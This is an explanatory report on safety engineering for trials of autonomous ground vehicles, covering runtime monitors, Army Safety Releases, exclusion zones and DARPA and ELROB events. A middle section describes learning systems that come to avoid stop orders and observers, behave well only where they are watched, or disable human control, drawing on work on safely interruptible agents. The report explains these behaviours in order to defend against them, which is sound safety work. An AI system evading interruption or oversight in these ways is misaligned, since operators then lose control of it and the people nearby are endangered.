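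The Department of Defense uses a broader term, "deterministic checkpoint", in its 2021 safety precepts for uncrewed systems. At a checkpoint, a person or a predictable program reviews what the autonomous software plans to do and can step in. The department cites the 2017 edition of ASTM's standard as an example. If people cannot supervise a function closely enough, it recommends considering checkpoints that limit how long the function runs, where it runs and how it moves the vehicle. One of its examples is a stability check for a UGV that runs on a different processor from the navigation software. If the left and right wheels are 1.2 metres apart and the centre of gravity is 0.8 metres up, the vehicle tips at a sideways acceleration of about 7.4 metres per second squared. A turn with an 8-metre radius at 8 metres per second would require 8 metres per second squared, so the check would reject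 it.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes this arrangement on a small wheeled rover. A Simplex design pairs a high-performance controller with a safe one. The researchers divided the rover's computer into two virtual machines. One runs the neural network and is connected to the internet. The other reads the laser scanner, runs the monitor and the safe controller, and has the only connection to the motors. An intruder who takes over the first machine therefore cannot drive the rover directly. But both machines run on the same circuit board, so they could fail together. Separate processors, as in the Pentagon's example, make that less likely.

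The researchers also say that a monitor should predict, because one bad command can carry a machine from a safe state to an unrecoverable one before the next check. In an earlier experiment with a balancing pendulum, they left prediction out because computing time was short and their estimate of the safe region was cautious. That would be a poor choice for a heavy vehicle, which needs many metres to stop. The pendulum experiment does include a useful way to prevent rapid switching between controllers. The safe controller took over when an instability index reached 1 and kept control until the index fell to 0.1.

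### What recent experiments found

Monitors and similar safety filters, which correct a command instead of replacing it, have improved results on small robots. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a ground robot drove through ten random arrangements of fixed obstacles. It completed all ten with either of two filters, while the best planner without a filter completed seven and the simpler planners at most four. The calculated safety value occasionally fell slightly below zero, meaning the robot broke its limit, but it hit nothing because the researchers had made the obstacles larger in the software than in reality. This is good evidence for generous margins, though ten successful runs are too few to show a low failure rate.

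These limits usually slow the vehicle down. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) reports that a camera-based filter reduced a wheeled robot's collisions, but the robot occasionally ran out of time because it slowed down in crowded areas. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) reports that a robot stayed within the intended 0.9 metres of its path, but at a lower average speed. On one path, the safe controller stayed in control for long periods after taking over. The researchers then ran the system on a Husky, a four-wheeled outdoor robot.

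How often a filter intervenes depends heavily on the layout. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a filter changed 8.45 per cent of an operator's commands in one equipment layout and 26.78 per cent in another. The researchers caution that these figures measure how often the filter acted, not how hard the task was. A high rate on a vehicle could mean that its software drives recklessly, or only that the testers drew the fence too tightly.

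A team therefore needs several measurements. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) is a good example, although its tests are simulated. For each method, the researchers ran 108 drives with faulty mission commands. They recorded how often the vehicle entered a restricted area, how often the backup took over and how often the monitor rejected an acceptable command.

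Engineers can also train a neural network to calculate the safety limit, but the limit may stop being valid when conditions change. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tests a second monitor that checks for this. Without that monitor and the stop it triggers, 83 of 180 faulty runs (46 per cent) left the safe region. The tests did not involve vehicles, but the result is a strong reason not to trust a learned limit by itself.

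### When a monitor overrules a person

A fence can also block a human driver, and the Pentagon's precepts are ambiguous about whether it should. The Pentagon wants uncrewed systems never to override human control, but also to reject commands that break predefined rules. If an operator steers towards a crowd and the fence applies the brakes, the vehicle follows the second precept but arguably violates the first.

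For a trial, the person in charge should set the fence beforehand, and the operator should not be able to move it from the driving controls. An order to stop should always be valid. A fence set this way also limits what an intruder can do, such as the outsider in one of the department's examples who takes over an uncrewed vessel and rams its host ship.

Few developers seem to let software take control away from a human operator. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) reports a survey of 34 respondents. In it, 30 per cent selected notifying a human operator as a way of handling errors, and only 3 per cent, or one person, selected taking control away from the operator.

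### Could the software work against its own stop?

An ordinary software fault can cancel a stop order. Suppose the order reaches the motor controller as a request for zero speed, over the same wires as the navigation program's commands. If that program sends a new speed 20 times a second, its next message overrides the stop almost immediately. This happens without the program having any goal that involves the stop, and engineers can fix it by making the stop latch, so that it stays in force until it is reset.

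A planner may avoid stops even when it is working correctly, because it chooses the actions that its model predicts will complete the task most efficiently. If engineers build its map of travel times from past runs, and the vehicle lost ten minutes whenever it passed the observers because they stopped it, the planner will route the vehicle around the observers as it would around a bog. A planner whose map contains only terrain and obstacles cannot do this. The risk is greater if the software can also change radio settings or switch between control modes.

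A system that learns by trial and error may begin to avoid stops even though nobody put them in its map. If stops reduce its reward, the numerical score it learns to increase, training favours behaviour that leads to fewer stops.

Demmick (2016), in *Advancing System Safety Precepts for Unmanned Systems*, listed an autonomous system "usurping" human control among the hazards that the Pentagon's 2007 guidance did not cover well enough. Under the 2021 precepts, programme offices should ensure that an uncrewed system cannot subvert an authorised human command, and the system must give up control when a person asks for it. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that switches off human control while learning to get past obstructions and then has a collision. The department admits that nobody knows whether designers can achieve full autonomy and still prevent a machine's goals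 from diverging from those of its users.

### Learning from interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), studied the learning problem mathematically. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for fetching one from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

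"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, during which it follows a different set of rules, such as "stand still". A learner is safely interruptible if, despite many interruptions, it eventually learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. It then has no reason to avoid or seek the interrupt button.

Whether this happens depends on how the learner updates its estimates. Suppose a UGV is choosing between a route past a gate and a detour worth 6. At the gate, driving on is worth 10 and standing still is worth 2, but observers stop the vehicle 80 per cent of the time. Two standard methods give different answers:

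- **Q-learning** values the gate by the best action available there, which is 10. The vehicle keeps choosing the gate.
- **Sarsa** values the gate by what the vehicle actually does there, which averages 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6. The vehicle learns to take the detour and so avoids the observers.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also showed that Sarsa can be repaired if, when somebody interrupts the robot, the update uses an action the robot's own policy might have chosen instead of the one imposed on it. They proved a weaker version for an idealised agent that can learn any predictable, computable environment, which suggests that greater intelligence does not by itself make a machine resist interruption.

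The main proofs depend on assumptions that a vehicle trial would struggle to meet.

| Assumption | Problem in a vehicle trial |
|---|---|
| The reward describes the task correctly | Observers often press the stop because of behaviour that the designers forgot to penalise |
| There are finitely many situations, and the learner can always get from one to any other | A wrecked vehicle cannot try again |
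| The learner tries every action in every situation, again and again without end | Some of those actions would kill people |
| A stop order sometimes has no effect, though less and less often | An emergency stop has to work every time |

The last assumption is the hardest to accept because it requires the vehicle to ignore some stop orders. If a stop always worked in some situation, the learner might never find out what would have happened there without it. One schedule that satisfies the proof ignores a share of stop orders equal to c/log t after t steps, where c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1, the vehicle would still ignore about 7 per cent of orders after a million steps, or 28 hours at ten decisions a second. A smaller constant reduces that share but also slows the learning. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) notes that the method works only if the share changes slowly enough. It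 proposes feeding the interrupted machine false inputs that make it appear to be still working and earning reward. That seems unwise for a vehicle whose sensors must detect people while it is stopped.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly, could easily be made safe in this sense. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a set of simple test environments, including one in which a learner can step on a button that disables its off-switch. The paper classifies both Sarsa and policy gradients, a common policy-search method, as not safely interruptible, although a simple change sometimes fixes this.

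### A stop that the software cannot reach

A more direct method is to put the stop where the driving software cannot affect it. The Department of Defense recommends that the mission-abort function be separate from the AI software, perhaps with its own path for commands. If the stop has an independent radio receiver and relay, the software cannot restore power after somebody presses the button, whether the trouble came from a fault, a planner or a learned habit.

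An operator still has to decide to press the remote stop. An operator who relies on the vehicle's own display may see a clear road when the software has missed a person. The software can also drive the vehicle out of radio range, although a stop that triggers on loss of signal will then halt it.

Even with separation, a Sarsa-like learner can learn where stops happen and drive differently there. If it behaves well near the observers and badly elsewhere, the trial will make the vehicle look safer than it is. Comparing the vehicle's logs from supervised and unsupervised parts of the course would help reveal this.

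Even a system that has stopped learning can react badly to interruptions. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a safety filter's corrections can push a learned robot controller into situations unlike its training examples. The paper's remedy is to train the controller on more varied demonstrations. A team should therefore test the driving software together with its monitor, including what the vehicle does after the software gets control back.

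### Switching learning off

The Department of Defense recommends that the operator be able to switch off a system's learning mode, in which the system changes its own knowledge or decision rules. With learning off, the vehicle may still record data and develop new rules, but it must not act on them, so that earlier test results still apply. If one of several identical vehicles keeps learning, tests of the others may no longer apply to it.

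Under a related precept, newly learned behaviour should not affect safety functions until someone has validated it. Elsewhere in the same guide, however, the department allows learning during a mission if the benefit justifies the risk of using unvalidated rules. That risk is rarely worth taking during a trial, because the team can let the vehicle collect data during the day, retrain the software afterwards and put the new version through the restrained tests before it drives again.

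Where a vehicle must learn as it drives, the department suggests keeping learned behaviour within fixed, verifiable limits. A vehicle might learn which of two tracks is smoother, for example, but not change its maximum speed or the position of its fence. Designers can also set a minimum confidence for the learned model, below which the vehicle refers the decision to a person. This works only if the vehicle can wait safely for an answer, so it should slow down or stop before referring the decision.

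## Letting the vehicle run free

Once the two-tonne prototype has passed its restrained tests and its on-board limits work, several people in the US Army share the decision to let it drive freely. The test team decides when the vehicle may leave its restraint and drive on a course. Before any soldiers use it, safety evaluators normally have to describe its hazards and limits in a Safety Release. The soldiers' commander then decides how much of the remaining risk to accept.

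The US Army Aberdeen Test Center's 2008 procedure requires testers to have shown, at a minimum, that the vehicle can stop safely whenever something uncontrolled or unsafe happens. They must also have tested every emergency system and trained the operators in emergency shutdown. From this work, they should learn in which conditions the vehicle can and cannot operate safely, and those conditions become the limits on its use. For example, a vehicle that testers have driven only on dry grass at up to 20 km/h might be released only for those conditions.

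The amount of evidence the testers need depends partly on where people will be standing. The Center also considers the vehicle's weapons, how it is controlled, how carefully the contractor develops software, and how reliably a crew can make the vehicle safe. An unarmed vehicle that one person drives across an empty field needs far less testing than an armed one that drives itself among soldiers.

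### Safety Release and Safety Confirmation

A Safety Release lets soldiers use equipment that the Army has not yet formally accepted for service. People sometimes confuse it with a Safety Confirmation, which comes later. The table follows the 2008 procedure.

| | Safety Release | Safety Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lets soldiers use and maintain the system in a test or experiment | Indicates that the system is ready for delivery to units |
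| Contents | Specific hazards, operating limits and required precautions | Whether the system meets specific safety requirements, the risk from hazards not adequately controlled, its limits, and problems that need more investigation |
| Validity | A set period or a single event | Indefinite, from a set date |

Neither document means a vehicle is free of hazards. A prototype could have a release valid for one week in a fenced valley and still be years away from a confirmation. The clearance Skyborne announced for its armed robot CODiAQ was a Limited Safety Release, so it did not mean the robot was ready for general issue.

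The US Army Evaluation Center, part of the Army's test command, writes the safety releases. Its evaluators identify the hazards, verify by test or analysis that the protective measures work, and determine the residual risk (Sumpter, 2025, *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*). The unit's commander uses the result in a separate risk assessment for the exercise.

### What the Army changed in 2025

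Until recently, each release expired on a fixed date and applied to one unit at one place, as Army regulations directed. Evaluators generally tried to reduce every risk to the lowest level possible for peacetime learning. By December 2025 the test command had changed its approach in several ways:

- A release can have a distant expiry date, or none, as long as nobody changes the system's hardware or software.
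- Evaluators have removed restrictive language.
- For each hazard, the release gives the risk both with and without protective measures, which leaves the commander more choice.
- The command has delegated the authority to sign releases to the lowest level.
- Some systems no longer need a release at all.

The workload helps explain the changes. For three large experiments in late 2025, evaluators wrote more than 34 releases for small drones and counter-drone equipment and 19 for other systems, including ground equipment. The command also introduced group releases, each covering many models, but only for certain small, unarmed commercial drones.

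Tying a release to the vehicle's configuration rather than a date makes sense, because a date shows little about whether the old test results still apply. For self-driving vehicles, however, the change may save less time than it appears to, because a company that updates its driving software every week would need an amended release every week.

A vehicle can also deteriorate while its recorded configuration stays the same. If worn linings reduce the prototype's braking from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, its braking distance from 10 metres per second grows from 12.5 to 16.7 metres. A release with no expiry date therefore needs a schedule of brake and emergency-stop checks. If the release is also no longer limited to a named location, somebody has to check that the ground at any new site resembles the ground at the original one.

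Showing both levels of risk is probably the most useful change. Suppose the release lists the risk of hitting a bystander as High without protective measures, and as Serious with an exclusion zone and a chase vehicle. A commander who wants to drop the chase vehicle can see that this would increase the risk. But the two grades do not show how much each measure contributes, so the commander should ask the evaluators before dropping just one.

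Delegating signatures shortens the wait for approval. It may also leave the decision to someone close to the exercise, who could find it hard to refuse a release the day before 500 soldiers arrive. Sumpter does not say who can now sign.

### Speed and caution

The main argument for speed is that soldiers keep doing dangerous jobs until robots are approved. Both sides in the war between Russia and Ukraine use ground robots for many kinds of mission, and US officials want to use them to keep troops out of danger, as DefenseScoop reported. Suppose that clearing a minefield by hand kills a soldier once in 200 jobs, and that a faulty robot would kill somebody once in 2,000. Over 2,000 jobs, the robot would save nine lives, even though few people would call it safe.

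That comparison only works if the job has to be done anyway. At a demonstration, the organisers can simply leave a risky robot parked.

The Army is under pressure to move quickly. On 1 October 2026 its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the creation of a command for autonomous systems, whose priorities for purchase and fielding by fiscal 2028 include autonomous combat vehicles and mine-breaching equipment. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) also describes the military reasoning, which is that drones and long-range weapons have made large groups of soldiers easy to find and attack. Releasing vehicles early has a technical benefit too, because soldiers using them on real ground soon find faults that would never appear while the vehicles were chained.

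The first reason for caution is that little is known about these vehicles. In an Army Research Laboratory simulation cited by Military Times, 13 soldiers operated a formation of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, including two robotic combat vehicles, over two weeks. They coordinated well and their workload stayed stable, but the simulation provides no evidence about whether a real vehicle will lurch at a person standing next to it.

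Soldiers who work beside a prototype may not know its faults and have usually had no say in whether to accept them. An accident could also cause a longer delay than the tests would have, as Kevin Fahey warned when he discussed the SWORDS robots.

A team that needs to run trials quickly can reasonably shorten paperwork and reuse evidence about an unchanged vehicle. It should still check the independent emergency stop and keep people just as far away, because those precautions take minutes and protect against faults that nobody has found yet.

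### How much room a runaway needs

Once the vehicle is unchained, testers rely on an exclusion zone, an area that people stay out of while the vehicle can move. A 2010 rule from the U.S. Army Aberdeen Test Center requires safe distances to allow for uncommanded movement at full throttle. It does not specify a distance in metres or how long the throttle might stay open, so testers have to decide both.

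Suppose the prototype accelerates from rest at 3 metres per second squared and no stop works. After time t, it has travelled a distance d = ½at² and reached a speed v = at. After five seconds it has gone ½ × 3 × 5² = 37.5 metres and is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), which is also the top speed assumed in the table.

| Time since the vehicle started moving | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|
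| 1 s | 1.5 m | 3 m/s |
| 2 s | 6 m | 6 m/s |
| 3 s | 13.5 m | 9 m/s |
| 5 s | 37.5 m | 15 m/s |
| 10 s | 112.5 m | 15 m/s |
| 60 s | 862.5 m | 15 m/s |

The vehicle needs much less room if its emergency stop works. With one second for the observer to react, 0.8 seconds of system delay and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the same surge ends after about 8.5 metres. A crowd 10 metres away would be beyond that distance, but under the Army's rule the team should also consider what happens if the stop fails.

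A 37.5-metre zone would give people at its edge five seconds to get away from a vehicle that nobody can stop, but it would not make them safe. Someone who takes two seconds to notice the danger and then runs sideways at 4 metres per second would get 12 metres out of the way. A crowd packed behind a rope could not move that fast. If a backup stop applied the brakes after five seconds, the vehicle would need another 28 metres to stop, so a zone designed around that backup should extend at least 66 metres.

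Beyond that, distance gives poor protection, because the vehicle covers 15 metres every second. The team needs something solid at the edge of the site, such as an earth bank or a ditch. At 15 metres per second, the two-tonne prototype has 225 kilojoules of kinetic energy, about 29 times as much as at 10 km/h, so a barrier that was adequate for a pen may not stop it.

The acceleration used to calculate how far a runaway could travel should be measured on the actual vehicle, with the lightest load it will carry. An electric vehicle that accelerates at 6 m/s² from rest covers 75 metres in five seconds. A runaway may also steer. On a curve with a 10-metre radius, it turns 45 degrees in less than 8 metres of travel, so people beside the vehicle need nearly as much room as people in front of it.

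The zone also has to move with the vehicle. For a straight route of one kilometre, keeping everyone 37.5 metres away means clearing about 8 hectares, more than 300 times the area that the 5-metre chain in the earlier example required. Testers cannot rely on the remote operator to spot people who wander in. The U.S. Army Aberdeen Test Center has testers map the blind spots that none of the operator's cameras cover and judge whether a person would fit in one.

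### The people who stay close

Some people have to be inside the zone, including the observer who follows in a chase vehicle with the emergency stop. The chase vehicle's crew is at risk if the UGV reverses. If the UGV accelerates backwards from rest at 2 metres per second squared towards a truck parked 20 metres behind it, the truck's driver has about 4.5 seconds to move. Following behind and to one side is safer than following in the UGV's tracks.

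A safety driver sits in the vehicle and needs no radio. The draft rules of ELROB, the European robot trial, allow one in vehicles that drive themselves under supervision, if the organisers agree and a judge rides along. The driver may intervene only in an emergency, and must then stop the vehicle completely, apply the handbrake if there is one, and put the gearbox in neutral. A safety driver helps only if the pedal and steering wheel can overpower the computer's actuators, which testers can check while the vehicle is on stands. A driver who has had nothing to do for an hour may also react slowly.

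Aberdeen uses blue warning lights and asks other test centres to pick a colour that nobody else on the site is using. Testers must check that the lights do not interfere with the vehicle's own equipment. The lights protect only people who know what they mean, so visitors need a briefing.

The US Army Aberdeen Test Center limits the test area to people the test needs. It also ranks the safety of people, buildings and other vehicles above that of the machine under test, so a team should be ready to wreck its prototype to keep it away from a crowd. Spectators stay out until someone has verified that the vehicle is safe to approach. One sensible sequence would be:

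1. Trigger the independent stop and wait for longer than its longest known delay.
2. Check from a distance that the brakes are on and the drive has no power, preferably without relying on the vehicle's own display.
3. Send one person in from the side to chock the wheels and disconnect the drive.
4. Let other people in only when that person reports that the vehicle is safe.

### DARPA's races, 2004 to 2007

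DARPA ran three races for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007. In the first, on 13 March 2004, a control vehicle with DARPA staff accompanied each robot along a 142-mile (229 km) route through the Mojave Desert. In the week before the race, inspectors examined the robots, tested their emergency stops and ran them over a 1.4-mile course. DARPA qualified 15 teams for the race, although only eight had completed that course.

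Two of the 15 withdrew. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists what happened to the other 13. Four never left the starting area: one hit a wall, one brushed a wall, one locked its brakes and one circled the wrong way. A fifth flipped over at its first right-angle turn. Team Caltech's vehicle, the Tahoe with the gas spring on its brake pedal, veered through a fence after 1.3 miles and could not get back. The robot that went farthest covered 7.4 miles.

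The results justify the walls and the empty desert. They also show that following a robot can be dangerous, since TerraMax, a large truck, repeatedly backed up when it sensed bushes. Stopping a robot could cause problems too. Officials paused one to let a recovery truck pass, and when the robot tried to set off again, a football-sized rock held it in place.

For the second race, on 8 October 2005, DARPA gave the teams wireless emergency stops to install, so that its staff could halt any robot using familiar equipment. A control vehicle with a stop transmitter followed each robot, and both its crew and the command centre could order a halt. Robots started five minutes apart, a gap of about 2.4 km at 18 mph (29 km/h), but Stanford's Stanley caught up with another robot and overtook it near the 100-mile mark.

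DARPA was also much stricter about which vehicles could run. Staff watched three runs by each of 118 vehicles on a course of about 200 metres, and invited 43 teams to a qualifying event. Of these, 23 finished the qualifying course at least once, and DARPA sent the 23 best performers to the race. Five robots completed all 132 miles, and DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that qualifying results closely matched race results.

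Letting the vehicles run free took a great deal of support and cost far more than chaining them to a concrete block. DARPA leased 30 pickup trucks as control vehicles, used four hilltop radio sites spread over 500 square miles (1,300 km²), and employed more than 200 people in the final two weeks.

TerraMax was still driving at sunset, about 80 miles into the route. Officials stopped it for the safety of the crew behind it, who would have had to follow a large robot in the dark. It spent the night in autonomous mode with its engine running, ready to resume the race, and at some point somebody stood beside it and added 5 gallons (19 litres) of diesel. Wheel chocks are a cheap second protection here, in case the stop order lapses.

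In the third race, the Urban Challenge of 3 November 2007, eleven robots drove through the streets of a former air base in California alongside 30 cars driven by professionals. DARPA had fitted the cars with safety cages, racing seats and fire-protection systems, and had laid more than four miles of barriers for the qualifying courses. A chase vehicle with an emergency stop followed every robot, and the operations centre could stop all the robots at once.

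One team's *DARPA Urban Challenge Technical Report* lists a purely mechanical emergency stop among the essential conditions for taking part.

DARPA's account of the event describes these measures in use. TerraMax went astray in a car park, and officials stopped it just before it entered a building. The robots from Cornell and MIT bumped sides at low speed when they tried to share a lane, and both continued after officials separated them. In eight days of qualifying, robots hit only one human-driven car.

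Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007* describes how race control called an "all pause" when several robots and chase cars got stuck together, stopping every robot and human-driven car. If officials had stopped only one robot, the others might have driven into it, as an uncrewed Navy boat hit a stalled one in 2025. Stopping every vehicle also lets people step onto the road without wondering which robot is still active. But it may leave some vehicles where they are in the way or likely to roll.

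### An observer for every vehicle

The Army was still using one observer per vehicle 15 years later. In summer 2022, soldiers at Fort Hood in Texas tested several types of robotic combat vehicle on tasks that included avoiding obstacles and firing on the move. Lieutenant Colonel Chris Orlowski, the Army's project manager, said a safety observer followed every vehicle in case of an incident. Military Times does not report what equipment the observers had, but they probably carried the independent stop that the Army's procedure calls for.

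Orlowski said the Army needed to "move away from that" if it wanted to field provably safe vehicles. A unit that sends 20 robots ahead to keep soldiers out of danger gains little if 20 observers have to drive behind them. But removing the observers does not make a vehicle provably safe. The Army would first need evidence that the on-board monitors and remote stops can replace them. It might get that evidence by keeping the observers in place and counting how often they had to intervene.

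ELROB used a different arrangement in June 2026, when 21 teams brought their robots to Thun in Switzerland. Under the draft rules, a team member accompanied each robot, carrying the wireless stop, and officials could order them to use it. The operator stayed at a control station without a view of the whole course and could contact the team member only through officials. In an emergency, the team member therefore had to act without waiting for instructions.

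Some tasks deliberately put people within the robots' reach. According to *ELROB 2026* (thecommunitypractitioner, 2026), a robot in the supply-carrying task first followed a person on foot to learn a route and then repeated it alone. If a robot following 5 metres behind a walking person suddenly accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, it reaches the person in 1.8 seconds. If an observer takes one second to react and the system takes another 0.8 to respond, the brakes only begin to act at that moment. A speed governor protects the person much better than an observer's stop command. If the robot cannot exceed 2 metres per second and the person is walking at 1.5, it needs ten seconds to close the same gap.

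The trial showed why somebody should still be nearby. Fraunhofer FKIE's *ELROB 2026* (2026) reports that many robots struggled in woodland, especially in narrow passages or around moving obstacles, and that the organisers found no system that met every requirement. After its communications failed, one team had to borrow a radio from a rival. Another team's motor driver failed before its run, so half the team drove to Stuttgart overnight for a replacement. A motor driver controls the current to the wheels, so a wrongly wired replacement could make a robot lurch. After such a repair, it would be worth testing the robot on stands for a few minutes, even with a start time approaching.

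*ELROB 2026* (Kolb, 2026) reports that about 300 guests attended the opening day and saw demonstrations of larger robots. None of these accounts mentions a runaway or an injury.

### Four vehicles and one operator

On 15 October 2026, one operator supervised four DARPA UGVs at Fort Knox, whereas the agency had previously used one control vehicle per robot. The UGVs came from RACER, a programme for off-road driving. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) had described the programme as fulfilling the promise of the agency's 2004 and 2005 races. According to Campbell and Slayton's *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (2026), US European Command had asked for the experiment to learn whether such vehicles could find enemy forces ahead of its troops.

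The lead vehicle climbed a hill while the other three waited. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped by itself. Two more vehicles advanced to support it, and a simulated rocket then struck a target about 300 yards (275 metres) away. About two dozen military and government visitors watched. This test was the first of the complete system, from satellite image to vehicles on the ground, according to OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which draws on an Army article. Until then, the team had tested parts of the system at the companies' sites.

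The published reports make clear that the operator received a cropped picture of each detection and had to approve any attack. They are much less clear about who could stop the vehicles. Operators watched the vehicles' movements and communications from a control room, but neither OKDIARIO nor Campbell and Slayton mention an independent emergency stop or a chase vehicle. A safety operator had followed RACER vehicles in 2023, so DARPA may have made a similar arrangement at Fort Knox.

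Having an operator approve shots does not prevent collisions. If an operator looks at each of four screens for five seconds in turn, a fault on one vehicle can go unseen for 15 seconds. At 5 metres per second, the vehicle travels 75 metres in that time. An alarm that sounds when a vehicle leaves its planned path would help, as would a button that stops all four vehicles at once, like the one DARPA's operations centre had in 2007.

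The Army's general test procedure covers several UGVs working near one another but explicitly excludes UGVs that work together. A team testing a cooperating group would therefore have to decide for itself what the other three vehicles should do when an observer stops one. If they are programmed to help it, they may drive towards the observer.

Tom's Hardware reports that soldiers are due to try the vehicles in December. Because the Army has not formally accepted the vehicles for service, the soldiers would normally need a Safety Release, unless the test command had waived it.
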